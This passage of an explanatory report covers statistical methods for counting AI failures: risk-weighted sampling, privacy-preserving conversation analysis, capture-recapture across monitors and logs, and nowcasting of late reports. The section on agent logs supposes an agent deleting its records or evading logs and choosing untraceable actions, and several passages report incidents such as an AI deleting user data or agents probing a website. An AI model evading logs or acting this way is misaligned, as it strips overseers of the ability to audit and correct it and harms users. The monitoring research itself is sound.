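The estimate averages 840, the true value. But about 89% of the time, reviewers find no failures in the low-risk group and the estimate is around 672. Most of the rest of the time, they find one there and the estimate is about 2,060. The standard error is about 490, compared with 770 for a simple random sample of the same size. Putting five sixths of the sample in the low-risk group would reduce the standard error only to about 410.

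Risk-weighted sampling therefore works much better for finding missed failures than for counting them, unless the risk score is very good. If the riskiest 1% held 99% of the missed failures, the standard error with an equal split would fall to about 150.

### Pinterest's daily measurement

Pinterest, the image-sharing platform, has used risk-weighted sampling every day for over a year. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how the company estimates the share of each day's views that went to content breaking a given policy. Each item gets a weight

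*w* = *C* × (*s* + ε),

where *C* is its number of views that day, *s* is a risk score from Pinterest's existing safety models, and ε is a small positive number. The chance of selecting an item in each draw is its weight divided by the total weight of all items. The ε gives even the lowest-scoring items some chance, and items without a score get a typical one, such as the day's median. A language model then labels the selected items, and the estimate divides each item's views by its chance of selection. The risk score affects which items the model labels but not the labels themselves.

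In three policy areas, weighting the sample by risk score as well as views raised the share of violations in it by factors of 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4, compared with weighting by views alone. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, Pinterest can typically detect a 5% to 6.5% change between two weekly averages. The estimates were only weakly correlated with confirmed user reports, so counting reports would have been a poor substitute.

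Giving the risk score too much influence makes the estimates worse. In a simulation with 10,000 labels, using the score narrowed the 95% interval by about 46%, and squaring it narrowed the interval by a further 15%. Raising it to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score, because a few low-scoring items had very large weights. When Dobi and colleagues made the score less accurate, the estimates stayed within 0.3% of the true value on average, but the intervals widened by 27% to 63%.

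An AI developer would probably gain less from this method. The simulated violation rate was 0.5%, about 400 times the rate of missed failures among the assistant's unflagged conversations. An 11-fold gain would raise the expected number of missed failures in a sample of 100,000 from 1.2 to about 13, far fewer than the 96 in the example above. Pinterest can also afford large samples because labelling with a model costs about 95% less than using people. A model that labelled the assistant's conversations might repeat the grader's mistakes, and people would still have to check its flags.

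### Conversations closed to review

No sampling method can cover conversations that reviewers are not allowed to read. Williams and colleagues excluded employees' conversations, all use of Codex and all use through OpenAI's API, in addition to the exclusions already described, such as temporary chats and business accounts. They caution that their rates best represent the remaining traffic. Their estimates therefore omit much of the work that AI agents do.

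Anthropic has similar limits. In 2026 it let three outside research groups study how people use Claude. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) explains that the samples included no Team, Enterprise or API customers. The sample from Claude Code, its coding agent, came only from consumers who had agreed to let the company use their data to improve its models.

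Users' choices also affect how far back a developer can look. According to Plushcap (2025), a website that summarises companies' blog posts, Anthropic announced in August 2025 that it would keep opted-in consumers' data for five years. The change did not apply to commercial or API customers. If Anthropic learns of a new kind of failure, it can search for old cases mainly in the data of consumers who opted in, and they may not be typical users.

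Some conversations are missing from the logs that developers can search. Some business customers have zero-retention agreements, under which the developer keeps no record of their use. Users also delete chats, perhaps sometimes because something went wrong in them. When people run an open-weight model on their own machines, its developer never receives the conversations.

### Bounding the unread part

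The hypothetical developer can't review 30 million of its 100 million conversations. If the failure rate there is *k* times the 3 per 100,000 in the reviewable logs, the overall rate per 100,000 is

0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 3*k* = 2.1 + 0.9*k*.

If *k* could be anything from 0 to 5, the overall rate is between 2.1 and 6.6. Even the lower figure, which assumes no failures in the closed conversations, is above the forecast of 2, so the assistant did worse than forecast. This conclusion is less secure if the developer allows for uncertainty about the reviewable logs. The rate in those logs, estimated from the confirmed flags, is between 2.5 and 3.5, which widens the overall range to between about 1.8 and 7.7 and so includes values below the forecast.

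The range from 2.1 to 6.6 depends on the assumption that the closed conversations are at most five times as risky as the open ones. It is not a confidence interval, and reading more of the open logs would not narrow it. Differences of that size are plausible if people use closed and open services for different purposes. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe disempowerment potential in about 8% of Claude conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development.

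The developer can narrow the range by bounding each kind of closed traffic separately. Suppose 20 million of the closed conversations come from businesses that mostly write code, and the developer is confident that they are no riskier than the open ones. The other 10 million are temporary chats and conversations of users who opted out, with a rate up to five times the open rate. The upper bound is then 2.1 + 0.2 × 3 + 0.1 × 15, or 4.2 per 100,000 instead of 6.6. Some businesses might also agree to an audit of their logs, so that their rate could be measured rather than assumed.

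For some deployments, a developer may not know whether its model was involved in a harmful event. Newsweek reported that a strike in the 2026 war on Iran killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Palantir's Maven system, which helped the US military strike its targets, reportedly ran Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what role, if any, Claude had in that strike, and said that a human makes the final decision. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India. Nothing public establishes that Claude failed, but a developer with so little information about a deployment can't count its failures or measure its exposure.

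### Clio and the loss of small groups

Developers can also analyse conversations with software that shows people only general patterns. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe Anthropic's system for this, now called Anthropic Insights. It works in several steps:

1. A model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted. Its instructions tell it to leave out private details.
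2. The software converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups conversations whose numbers are similar.
3. It discards groups with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. A model writes a title and summary for each remaining group, again without private details.
5. Another model checks the summaries and removes any group whose summary still contains private information.

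Clio is cheap and fairly accurate for common topics. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. Clio placed 94% of 19,476 artificial conversations under the right broad topic, compared with 84% in a separate set about harmful topics.

The minimum group size protects people whose conversations are unusual, but it can also hide rare failures. Each sample in Anthropic's pilot with outside researchers had 250,000 conversations. A sample of that size from the hypothetical assistant would contain only about 7 or 8 failures. If the minimum were 50 conversations, Clio would discard these failures even if it put them all in one group. A sample would need about 1.7 million conversations to contain 50 failures on average.

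In practice, the failures would probably end up in groups with ordinary conversations. A conversation containing a wrong dose of a heart medicine would join thousands of other questions about medicines, and the group's summary would describe what most of them had in common. Anthropic sometimes merges groups that are too small, which can hide a failure in the same way. The company also plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially to improve privacy. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is "not useful" for identifying rare behaviours, even very consequential ones.

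When Anthropic uses Clio for its own safety work, it keeps the small groups and skips the final privacy check, and a few authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. Staff have used these runs to find networks of accounts producing spam. Such runs could reveal a rare failure to Anthropic, but outside researchers receive only the results with the privacy limits in place.

Anthropic recommends measuring rates by having the model sort every conversation into fixed categories, rather than by comparing the sizes of Clio's groups. Sharma and colleagues did this, and their results imply about 1,140 cases of severe reality distortion among 1.5 million conversations. At the assistant's failure rate, the same sample would contain about 45. They first screened the conversations with a cheaper model, which kept only about 90% of the relevant ones.

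### Private totals

Clio relies on models following instructions to leave out private details, which nobody can guarantee. Differential privacy offers a mathematical limit instead. For any possible result *E*, adding or removing one conversation may change its probability only so much:

Pr(*E* with the conversation) ≤ e^ε × Pr(*E* without it) + δ,

and the same holds with the two reversed. Here δ is a very small number, and ε, which is unrelated to Pinterest's, sets how strict the limit is. Smaller values give more privacy.

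The usual way to protect a total is to add random noise to it. If each conversation adds at most 1 to the total and ε is 1, Laplace noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4. This would hardly change the assistant's count of 1,260 confirmed failures, but it could easily turn a count of 2 into 0 or 4. Protecting everything one person wrote requires more noise. If a person can contribute up to 50 conversations, the standard deviation rises to about 71, or about 6% of 1,260. So protecting privacy reduces accuracy only slightly when the developer already knows which failure to count and the count is large.

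Discovering failures that nobody has thought to count is much harder. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) built *Urania*, a differentially private alternative to Clio, and tested it on public chats. It protects each conversation individually rather than all of a user's conversations together. At the weakest privacy setting they tested, Urania's summaries included 72% of the topics found by a simplified, non-private version of Clio. At the strongest setting, the share fell to 8%, and the number of conversation groups fell from about 3,700 to 300.

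Slightly tightening the weakest privacy setting reduced the number of summaries by 11% but topic coverage by 36%. The researchers suspect that the method systematically excludes some kinds of conversation. Someone reading the summaries might not notice these gaps. When a model compared the two systems' summaries of the same conversations, it preferred the private ones 62% to 70% of the time.

In *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation*, Razeghi (2026) instead measures a list of concepts chosen in advance and reports the ten with the largest totals. When Razeghi planted examples of a rare concept in the data, the concept seldom appeared in the report unless there were many examples. However, two of the method's three versions add noise to every total before choosing the top ten, so a developer using them could also publish the noisy total for a rare failure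 without weakening the privacy guarantee.

Google has built similar protections into a working system. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes processing users' data in trusted execution environments, sealed parts of a computer whose contents even its operator should be unable to read. Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* adds that outsiders can inspect what the system does with the data. A developer could use such a system to run its grader on logs that no employee may open and release only a noisy total. That would replace part of the guess about the closed 30% with a measurement, though nobody could check the grader's flags in those logs.

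### Privacy against measurement

The case for keeping reviewers out is strongest for random samples. Tamkin and colleagues report that an automated check of 5,000 Claude conversations found information that could identify a person or a specific group in about 10% of them. Reviewers reading 100,000 random conversations would therefore see such information in about 10,000 of them to find roughly one missed failure. Risk-weighted sampling finds many more failures for the same amount of reading, but it selects the conversations about illness, self-harm and family trouble that users would least want a stranger to see. If users learned of this, some might switch to temporary chats, which the developer can't review.

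Privacy risks remain even when no human reads the logs. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes an attack that recovered medical details from up to 65% of artificial target chats in a local copy of Clio. Anthropic considers this kind of attack extremely difficult in practice, and the outside specialists it hired to test the pilot's data could not identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the specialists did not adequately test for attacks like theirs.

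Mistakes in automated analysis are hard to find unless people can read some of the conversations. Anthropic had its outside partners test their questions on WildChat, whose conversations anyone can read, but some questions that worked well there gave misleading categories on real Claude conversations. The company withheld all the results of one question from Oxford researchers because it strongly suspected that the wording had misled the model. Anthropic also warns that a model asked to name a problem in every conversation will name one even where nothing went wrong.

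A developer can limit the intrusion by having people measure only the grader's errors while software produces the totals. Tamkin and colleagues had people check Clio's summaries against 200 conversations, half random and half flagged as potentially harmful, and found that 96% of the summaries were accurate. That sample would be far too small to measure how many rare failures a grader misses, since 100 random conversations with the assistant have only a 0.3% chance of containing a failure. The developer could ask users for permission to read a much larger sample, but people who agree may have different conversations from those who refuse.

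## Estimating failures missed by every source

Reading random unflagged conversations would eventually show how many failures the hypothetical assistant's grader missed, but a sample of 100,000 contains only about one missed failure. Capture-recapture avoids most of this reading by comparing two incomplete sources. Ecologists use it to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some fish, tag and release them, and later catch a second batch. If 60% of the second batch have tags, the first catch probably included about 60% of the fish.

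For the assistant, the first catch is the 1,260 failures that the grader flagged and reviewers confirmed. Suppose the developer builds a second monitor that works differently and doesn't use the grader's flags. With it, reviewers find 210 failures in the same logs, 126 of which are among the 1,260.

Let *n*₁ and *n*₂ be the numbers of failures that the two sources find, *m* the number that both find, and *N* the unknown total. If the sources work independently, the grader should catch about the same share of the second monitor's failures as of all failures:

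*m*/*n*₂ ≈ *n*₁/*N*, which gives *N* ≈ *n*₁ × *n*₂ ÷ *m*.

Statisticians call this the Lincoln-Petersen estimate. The grader caught 126, or 60%, of the 210 failures that the second monitor found. Dividing the grader's total of 1,260 by 60% gives 2,100, the true number of failures in the reviewable logs. The two sources found 1,344 different failures between them, so both missed 756. In effect, the developer has measured the grader's sensitivity without first collecting a set of known failures.

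The estimate tends to be too high when the overlap is small, and it is infinite when there is none. Douglas Chapman published a version in 1951 that reduces both problems:

(*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1) ÷ (*m* + 1) − 1.

Chapman's estimate for the assistant is 2,094 failures, with a 95% interval from about 1,880 to 2,310, or 2.7 to 3.3 per 100,000 reviewable conversations. If the second monitor had found only five failures and the grader had missed them all, the estimate would be 7,565, which is finite but far too uncertain to use.

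### When both sources favour the same failures

Now suppose the overlap is 168 instead of 126. The estimate falls to 1,575, a quarter below the true number. The 95% interval also narrows, to about 1,480–1,670, so the wrong estimate looks more precise than the correct one. The developer cannot detect the error from the three counts, because they are exactly what two independent sources would be expected to produce if there were 1,575 failures.

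This could happen if some failures are obvious, such as a plainly wrong dose, and others are subtle, such as not asking about an important symptom.

| Failures | True number | Grader finds | Second monitor finds | Both find | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | 900 | 810 | 170 | 153 | 900 |
| Subtle | 1,200 | 450 | 40 | 15 | 1,200 |
| **All together** | **2,100** | **1,260** | **210** | **168** | **1,575** |

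The sources are independent within each group, so the formula works for each group separately. Applied to all failures at once, it gives too low a total because both sources are better at finding conspicuous failures. A developer who records each failure's group can add the two estimates and get 2,100. The interval is much wider, roughly 1,630 to 2,480 using Chapman's version, because only 15 subtle failures appear in both sources. The developer also has to choose the right groups. If the grader and the second monitor both do badly in Portuguese and nobody records the language, the estimate will still be too low.

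If the sources are otherwise independent, only one of them needs to have an equal chance of finding every failure. A developer can ensure this by choosing the second source's cases at random. Ge, Zhang and colleagues did this in *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) to count breast cancer recurrences in Atlanta. They drew 200 patients at random from a cancer registry, had staff review their medical records, and combined the results with existing reports of recurrence. The random selection made the two sources independent. For the assistant, a random sample would again have to be enormous.

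Dependence can also make an estimate too high. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes an attempt to count citation links by searching for them by label and by name. The search by name found only 21.4% of the citations by label, partly because an author who has cited something one way doesn't need to cite it the other way. Similarly, a user who has complained to the assistant in the chat may see no reason to also send the developer a report.

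### Matching records of the same failure

The developer has to recognise when two sources have found the same failure, which is easy if both record a conversation identifier. Otherwise, staff might miss 21 of the 126 matches, which would raise the estimate from 2,100 to 2,520. False entries also raise the estimate. If the second monitor's list also contained 42 harmless conversations, none of them would be on the grader's confirmed list, and the estimate would again be 2,520.

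Merging records of different failures makes the estimate too low. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that their software could merge separate incidents involving the same product and action, such as several cases of Claude deleting a user's data, so they checked every group of three or more posts by hand.

Both sources must also cover the same fixed set of failures, which statisticians call a closed population. The estimate of 2,100 leaves out the 900 failures in conversations that the developer can't review, because neither the grader nor the second monitor reads them. If both sources are slow to process conversations from the last week of the month, the estimate will also omit many of that week's failures.

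### Adding a third source

With three sources, a developer can measure some of the dependence that can't be measured with two. Suppose the overlap between the grader and the second monitor is still 168 failures, and a follow-up study of users finds one failure in six, whether or not the other sources found it.

| | Follow-up finds | Follow-up misses |
|---|---|---|
| Grader and second monitor both find | 28 | 140 |
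| Only the grader finds | 182 | 910 |
| Only the second monitor finds | 7 | 35 |
| Neither finds | 133 | unknown |

All four numbers in the follow-up column are known, so the developer can calculate the odds ratio between the grader and the second monitor among these failures as (28 × 133) ÷ (182 × 7), or about 2.9. If the two were independent, the ratio would be 1. If the same ratio applies in the other column, the unknown number is 665. Adding it to the 1,435 known failures gives a total of 2,100, so using the third source corrects the error.

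A log-linear model does this for all three pairs of sources at once. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be 1 if a given source found the failure and 0 if it did not. The model is

ln(expected count) = β₀ + β₁*a* + β₂*b* + β₃*c* + β₁₂*ab* + β₁₃*ac* + β₂₃*bc*.

The one-letter terms describe how many failures each source finds, and the two-letter terms describe the dependence between each pair of sources. For failures that every source missed, *a*, *b* and *c* are all zero, so the model estimates their number as *e* raised to the power β₀.

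The model has seven parameters and the table has seven known counts, so the developer cannot also estimate a term for *abc*. The developer has to assume that this term is zero, meaning that the odds ratio between any two sources is the same whether or not the third found the failure. The developer cannot test this assumption with the data. If the assistant had another 1,000 failures that none of the three sources could detect, the seven counts would be identical and the estimate would still be 2,100 instead of 3,100. A fourth source would raise the number of known counts to 15 and let the developer estimate dependence among three sources, but not among all four. The developer has to make an assumption about the failures that every source missed, however many sources there are.

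Log-linear models also cannot show why sources overlap. Bhuyan and Chatterjee (2022), in *Estimating Prevalence of Post-war Health Disorders Using Capture-recapture Data*, distinguish two reasons. One source may influence another, as when a news story prompts a user to send a report, or some cases may be easier to find through every source. The two can be hard to tell apart in the data. A developer who knew the reason for the overlap could try to correct for it, for instance by removing reports that followed a news story.

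### Bounds on dependence

Rather than assume that two sources are independent, a developer can assume that their dependence is within certain limits. When the overlap is 168, the grader and the second monitor find 1,302 different failures between them. If they were independent, both would miss 273. In general, the total is

1,302 + 273 × odds ratio.

| Odds ratio | Failures in the reviewable logs | Rate per 100,000 |
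|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,575 | 2.3 |
| 1.5 | 1,712 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 1,848 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 2,121 | 3.0 |

The true ratio is about 2.9, so a developer who assumed it was between 1 and 2 would get a range that excludes the truth. The limits are still an assumption, but readers can see them and substitute their own.

Bounds can be enough to judge a forecast. The developer's forecast of 2 per 100,000 corresponds to 1,400 failures in the reviewable logs. The estimate would be that low only if the odds ratio were about 0.36, which would mean that each source tended to find what the other missed. If the developer is confident that both sources favour conspicuous failures, it can conclude, without knowing how strong the dependence is, that the assistant did worse than forecast in these logs.

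### Actions missing from an agent's logs

An AI agent may take harmful actions that appear in none of its logs, for example because the logging software crashed or the agent deleted the record. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested whether capture-recapture could count such actions. In the main experiment, two programs replayed recorded agent sessions, and a hidden ledger kept the true count. An action could leave a record in the caller's log, the receiver's log, and the end state, meaning the files, orders and sent messages that existed when the run ended. During each run in the main condition, Theodoro cut off both logs for 15 to 45 seconds by shutting down the software that delivered them. Each run contained 316 to 353 actions, and on average 6.8% of them left no record in any of the three places.

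The estimate treated the two logs as one source and the end state as the other. Its 95% interval contained the true count in 269 of the 277 runs analysed, and the typical error was about 4 actions. But Theodoro had planned 300 runs and excluded 23 for technical faults, most of them apparently because the laptop running the experiment slept or ran low on battery. If the excluded runs count as misses, the result is 269 of 300, too close to the study's 90% target to show that the method met it. The runs also reused the same 216 sessions, so they are less independent than their number suggests.

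Without the end state, the two logs gave an interval that contained the true count in only 10 of the 277 runs, and an estimate that was too low by 54 actions on average. The same outage had removed records from both logs, much as two graders may miss the same failures.

Theodoro also took complete records of agent sessions and simulated various losses. When the method's assumptions held, about 95% of the intervals contained the true count.

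| Problem | Share of intervals containing the true count |
|---|---|
| Matching records by what the action did, without an exact identifier | 89% in one environment, 40% in another |
| A tool that ran many actions while the logs listed only one | 76% |
| Logs lost a fifth more of the actions that the end state could not show | 19% |
| Logs lost actions in blocks of 12 | 56% |

None of these failures was apparent from the estimates themselves. In the worst case in the table, the intervals were barely wider than when the method worked. Theodoro therefore gives six conditions to check by reviewing how a system is built:

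1. No trusted counter numbers every action. If one exists, an auditor can simply read it.
2. Exact identifiers link the records of each action.
3. At least two logs list every action separately, whichever route it takes, and no log loses a whole batch at once.
4. One source is of a different kind from the others, as the end state was.
5. The actions that the logs lose together are as visible to that source as the rest.
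6. The interval allows for losses that come in blocks.

The fifth condition repeats the untestable assumption. It held on average in the main experiment, where the end state showed 59.6% of the actions that both logs had lost and 60.4% of the others. Individual runs varied more. After seeing the results, Theodoro tried an interval that allowed odds ratios from 1 to 1.5, and it contained the true count in 271 of the 277 runs. An auditor of a real system would have to choose those limits without knowing the true count.

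Theodoro works on a commercial AI gateway, a product that agents' requests pass through, and so may benefit from interest in auditing agents. According to the paper's disclosure, the studies used nothing from that product. The code and data are public, so others can check the results. The live experiment covers only one software setup, in which no one tried to hide anything. A real agent that evaded its logs might also choose actions that leave no trace in the end state.

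### Choosing sources for AI failures

An AI developer usually has several sources to choose from, but many pairs have obvious reasons to overlap too much or too little.

| Pair of sources | Likely problem | Likely effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Two graders built on the same model | They miss the same failures | Too low |
| A grader and user reports | Both favour obvious failures | Too low |
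| User reports and support tickets | Some users choose one or the other, while persistent users send both | Could go either way |
| Outside researchers and the press | Journalists write about what researchers publish | Too low |
| A grader and follow-up of what happened to users | Fewer reasons to miss the same failures | Probably closer |

Unlike a second monitor, user reports can come from conversations the developer isn't allowed to read. Of the assistant's 30 user reports, about 13 would match one of the 1,260 confirmed failures if users were equally likely to report every failure. Chapman's formula then gives about 2,800 failures in all 100 million conversations, close to the true 3,000, but with a 95% interval from about 1,750 to 3,830. If users are more likely to report failures that the grader also finds easily, and 17 reports match, the estimate falls to about 2,200.

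Outside researchers' findings are harder to include because they often come from the researchers' own tests, so they can't appear in the developer's logs of ordinary use. Published findings also depend on who looks for failures. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of publicly disclosed failures of AI agents, got its largest block of records from a single research site, and companies that disclose more appear in it more often.

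The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor are a particularly poor pair for estimating missed failures, because both rely on news stories. A third collection, the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies repository (AIAAIC), also relies mainly on news and trade media, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025). Suppose 10,000 harms occur and 500 reach the news. One database records 300 of them, another records 200, and they share 120. The estimate is 300 × 200 ÷ 120, or 500, which equals the number of harms that reached the news but omits the other 9,500.

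The databases may also copy from one another, which would increase their overlap and lower the estimate. A contributor table in *Kaleidoscope Academic Conference Proceedings 2024* (2024) credits AIAAIC with 25 entries, apparently in the AI Incident Database. Differences in scope have the opposite effect. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) notes that AIAAIC accepts controversies as well as incidents, while the AI Incident Database covers harms and near harms. A controversy that harmed nobody could therefore appear only in AIAAIC.

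Nobody seems to have published how many incidents each pair of databases shares. May, Krüger and Leich (2024) came close in *SoK*, where they combined four collections to study safety and security incidents. Removing duplicates reduced 648 relevant entries to 442, and they describe the three smaller collections as largely repeating AIAAIC. The overlap is therefore substantial, but the formula requires a separate count for each pair.

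Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, merged a larger set of incident records to compare AI incidents with companies' disclosures to investors. They ended up with 9,001 incidents, 2,872 from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC combined and 6,129 from the OECD's monitor after removing incidents already in the other two. Software proposed possible matches among records dated within 45 days of each other, and a language model decided which described the same incident. They told the model to keep records apart when unsure, because a wrong merge would erase an incident. That rule was sensible for their purpose, but in capture-recapture every missed match raises the estimate.

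Matching entries across databases is difficult even for a careful reader. Mengesha and colleagues found that the OECD's monitor tends to include stories that combine several events, and that the AI Incident Database sometimes gives closely related events a single title. One OECD entry may therefore correspond to several entries in the AI Incident Database, or to part of one.

### Estimating deaths on the Mediterranean route

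Estimates of migrant deaths in the central Mediterranean show how to report such a calculation responsibly when the sources depend on one another. The Missing Migrants Project of the UN's International Organization for Migration recorded 25,712 deaths in 1,562 incidents from 2014 to 2025. In *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route*, Zens and Sigman (2026) estimated how many deaths the project had missed. They sorted its sources into four groups: the UN and other international bodies, governments, charities, and the media.

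They expected these groups to depend on one another, since journalists often use government press releases. Their model therefore divides incidents into classes with different chances of reaching each group of sources, and lets those chances vary with the year and the number of deaths. The number of deaths matters because the sources were more likely to report large shipwrecks, whereas 35% of the recorded incidents involved a single death. Multiplying the recorded deaths by the ratio of estimated to recorded incidents would be correct only if the missing incidents were as deadly, on average, as the recorded ones.

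Zens and Sigman report 95% ranges of 31,922 to 41,413 for deaths and 2,170 to 2,952 for incidents. At those totals, the project's records would include 62% to 81% of the deaths but only 53% to 72% of the incidents. They repeated the analysis with three groups of sources and with five to test whether the results depended on the grouping.

They also specify that they estimated the number of deaths this project did not document. One team collected the records from all four groups of sources. If the team found an incident in a UN report and didn't record that a newspaper had covered it too, the data would show less overlap than there was, and the estimate could be too high. Anyone who applied the method to the news reports attached to each entry in the AI Incident Database would face the same problem, and the further problem that nearly all of the sources would be journalists.

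## Correcting recent counts for late reports

At the end of the month, the hypothetical assistant's developer has recorded 882 failures. Its grader and reviewers will eventually flag and confirm 1,260, so 378 have yet to be recorded. The developer can estimate that number from how quickly failures were recorded in earlier months, without a better grader or a second source.

### Four kinds of delay

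Time can pass between an AI system's output and the harm it causes, between the harm and its discovery, between discovery and the first report, and between that report and a confirmed record.

Harm sometimes follows within days of an AI system's use. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) describes cases that the AI Incident Database added between February and April 2026. In one, a US Border Patrol agent allegedly claimed in January that facial recognition had identified someone observing immigration officers in Minneapolis. Three days later, the observer reportedly lost access to Global Entry, a programme for faster border checks.

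Discovery can take much longer if nobody checks the output. Atherton's next roundup lists a case from August 2024 in which India's National Company Law Tribunal reportedly relied on precedents that an AI system had invented. The database added the case in mid-2026, but the dates don't show how much of that delay came before anyone looked up the precedents.

Some harms are reported through lawsuits. A Colorado man died in November 2025, and a lawsuit filed in January 2026 alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide. The AI Incident Database added the case within about four months of the filing. Reports can come sooner when the affected organisation notices the problem itself. According to the database, AI agents run by a testing firm tried to exploit the website of the research organisation Epoch AI in late October 2026, and Epoch AI published an account on November 15.

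The stages don't always happen in this order. ChatGPT reportedly flagged a user's violent chats before a school shooting in British Columbia in February 2026. An analyst therefore has to choose which date to use for a failure. For a rate per conversation, the date of the output works best, because it places the failure in the same month as the conversation in the denominator. Some harms have no usable date, such as the disinformation campaigns Paeth and colleagues describe, which run for months and keep changing.

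### Why the latest months seem to improve

Suppose the running example describes April, and every failure that reaches the developer's record does so within two months. At the end of April, the record looks like this:

| Month of failure | Recorded the same month | One month later | Two months later | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 700 | 200 | 100 | 1,000 |
| February | 770 | 220 | 110 | 1,100 |
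| March | 840 | 240 | not yet known | 1,080 |
| April | 882 | not yet known | not yet known | 882 |

The assistant's failures have risen every month, but the recorded totals have fallen since February because the March and April failures have had less time to be reported. Statisticians call this right truncation. It affects every record that sorts events by when they happened, so the counts for the latest months are nearly always too low.

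The table is a reporting triangle, named after the shape of its empty corner. January and February are complete. Of their 2,100 failures, the developer recorded 1,470 (70%) in the same month and 1,890 (90%) by the end of the next. The correction is

estimated final count = count so far ÷ share normally recorded by that age.

This gives 1,080 ÷ 0.9 = 1,200 for March and 882 ÷ 0.7 = 1,260 for April.

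The developer should not calculate these shares from all four months together, because that would make the April estimate too low. Of the 4,062 failures recorded so far, 3,192 (79%) were recorded in the month they occurred. This share is too high because April's late reports are still missing. Dividing April's count by it would give only 1,122 failures.

The correction also goes wrong if reporting speeds up or slows down. If reviewers fell behind in April and recorded only 55% of the month's cases, the final count will be 882 ÷ 0.55, or about 1,604. After allowing for the closed logs and the grader's misses, the failure rate is then 3.8 per 100,000 conversations instead of 3.0.

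The developer can check for such a slowdown by looking at its queue. The grader flags 4,760 conversations a month. If reviewers have read 3,332 of them and confirmed 882 failures, the 1,428 unread flags should contain about 378 more. This estimate doesn't depend on how fast reviewers worked in earlier months. It will be too high if reviewers read the most alarming flags first, since a smaller share of the unread ones will then be real failures.

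### Nowcasting

Estimating the final count for a recent period is called nowcasting. A standard model treats each cell of the triangle as a random count:

*n*(*t*, *d*) ~ Poisson(λ(*t*) × *p*(*t*, *d*)).

*n*(*t*, *d*) is the number of failures from month *t* that enter the record *d* months later, λ(*t*) is the expected final count for month *t*, and *p*(*t*, *d*) is the probability that a case is recorded after *d* months. Because *p* depends on *t*, the delays can change over time. Many versions replace the Poisson distribution with the negative binomial, which allows more variation. Software then simulates the empty cells many times, adds the recorded cases, and reports the median total with a 95% prediction interval.

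The models differ mainly in how they let the delays vary. *Correcting for Reporting Delays in Cyber Incidents* (Sangari and Dallal, 2022) reviews several. It describes a 1994 model by Lawless that uses random effects to follow trends but handles long delays poorly. Höhle and an der Heiden published a Bayesian version in 2014, which they developed for an outbreak of *E. coli* in Germany.

For the assistant, if the share recorded so far (*F*) is known exactly, the standard error of the estimated final count is √(882 × (1 − *F*)) ÷ *F*. The 95% interval is about 1,214 to 1,306 if *F* is 70%, and 1,533 to 1,675 if it is 55%. These intervals don't overlap, so an interval based on the wrong share can be narrow and still exclude the true count. If the share has varied between 55% and 75% in past months, the developer should report a range at least as wide as 1,176 to 1,604.

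### Evidence from data breaches

Data breaches, like AI failures, may go undiscovered for months. In *Bayesian Nowcasting Data Breach IBNR Incidents*, Xu, Sun and Zhao (2024) fitted a negative binomial model to US breaches from 2018 to 2022 and compared its estimates with the breaches that came to light in 2023. ("IBNR" is an insurance term for "incurred but not reported".) The counts below are the paper's reported costs divided by its assumed cost of $4.35 million per breach.

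| Month of breach, 2022 | Known by the end of December | Nowcast | Known within about a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | 136 | 184 | 162 |
| October | 74 | 139 | 129 |
| November | 71 | 155 | 146 |
| December | 155 | 265 | 272 |

At the end of December, breaches seemed to have fallen slightly from October to November. Later data showed a 13% rise, and the nowcast had predicted a rise of about 12%.

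Across all of 2022, the model estimated 1,722 breaches and the later data contained 1,681, an error of 2%. But 1,309 of those were already known, so a fairer test is the part the model had to predict. It predicted 413 more breaches and 372 appeared, an error of 11%, which is still good. Its average error per cell was 2.3 breaches, compared with 5.4 to 14.4 for four standard insurance methods. The chain ladder had the largest error. Like the simple correction above, it assumes that reports arrive in the same proportions for every month.

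The paper gives its sample as 859 incidents over six years, but its figures imply more than that for 2022 alone. When fitting and testing the model, Xu and colleagues also left out every breach with a delay of more than a year, so their results don't show how well it would predict those breaches.

Sangari and Dallal tried to include longer delays in their correction. Their raw counts of US cyber incidents fell after 2016, but the corrected counts rose. Among incidents that came to light fairly quickly, the average delay grew from under 60 days before 2016 to about 140 days in early 2018, so a correction based on the older delays would have been too small.

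The method was tested by predicting how many incidents the record would contain a year later. Using data through the end of 2017, it predicted too few incidents for the most recent months. Using data through the end of 2018, it mostly predicted too many, although it was close for the most recent months. It may therefore be possible to tell whether incidents are rising or falling well before it is clear by how much.

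Placeholder dates can also distort estimates of reporting delays. Sangari and Dallal found large spikes in incidents dated January 1 and excluded those incidents when estimating delays. People had apparently entered that date when they knew only the year. The AI Incident Database dates one deepfake scam January 1, 2020, which may also be a placeholder.

### Delays in AI incident records

Abraham and colleagues corrected their counts of two kinds of incident in the AI Incident Database for late reports. They calculated each delay by subtracting the incident date from the report date, and discarded delays that were negative or over five years, about 8% to 13% of records. They then scaled up the counts for the latest months according to the share of reports they expected to be missing.

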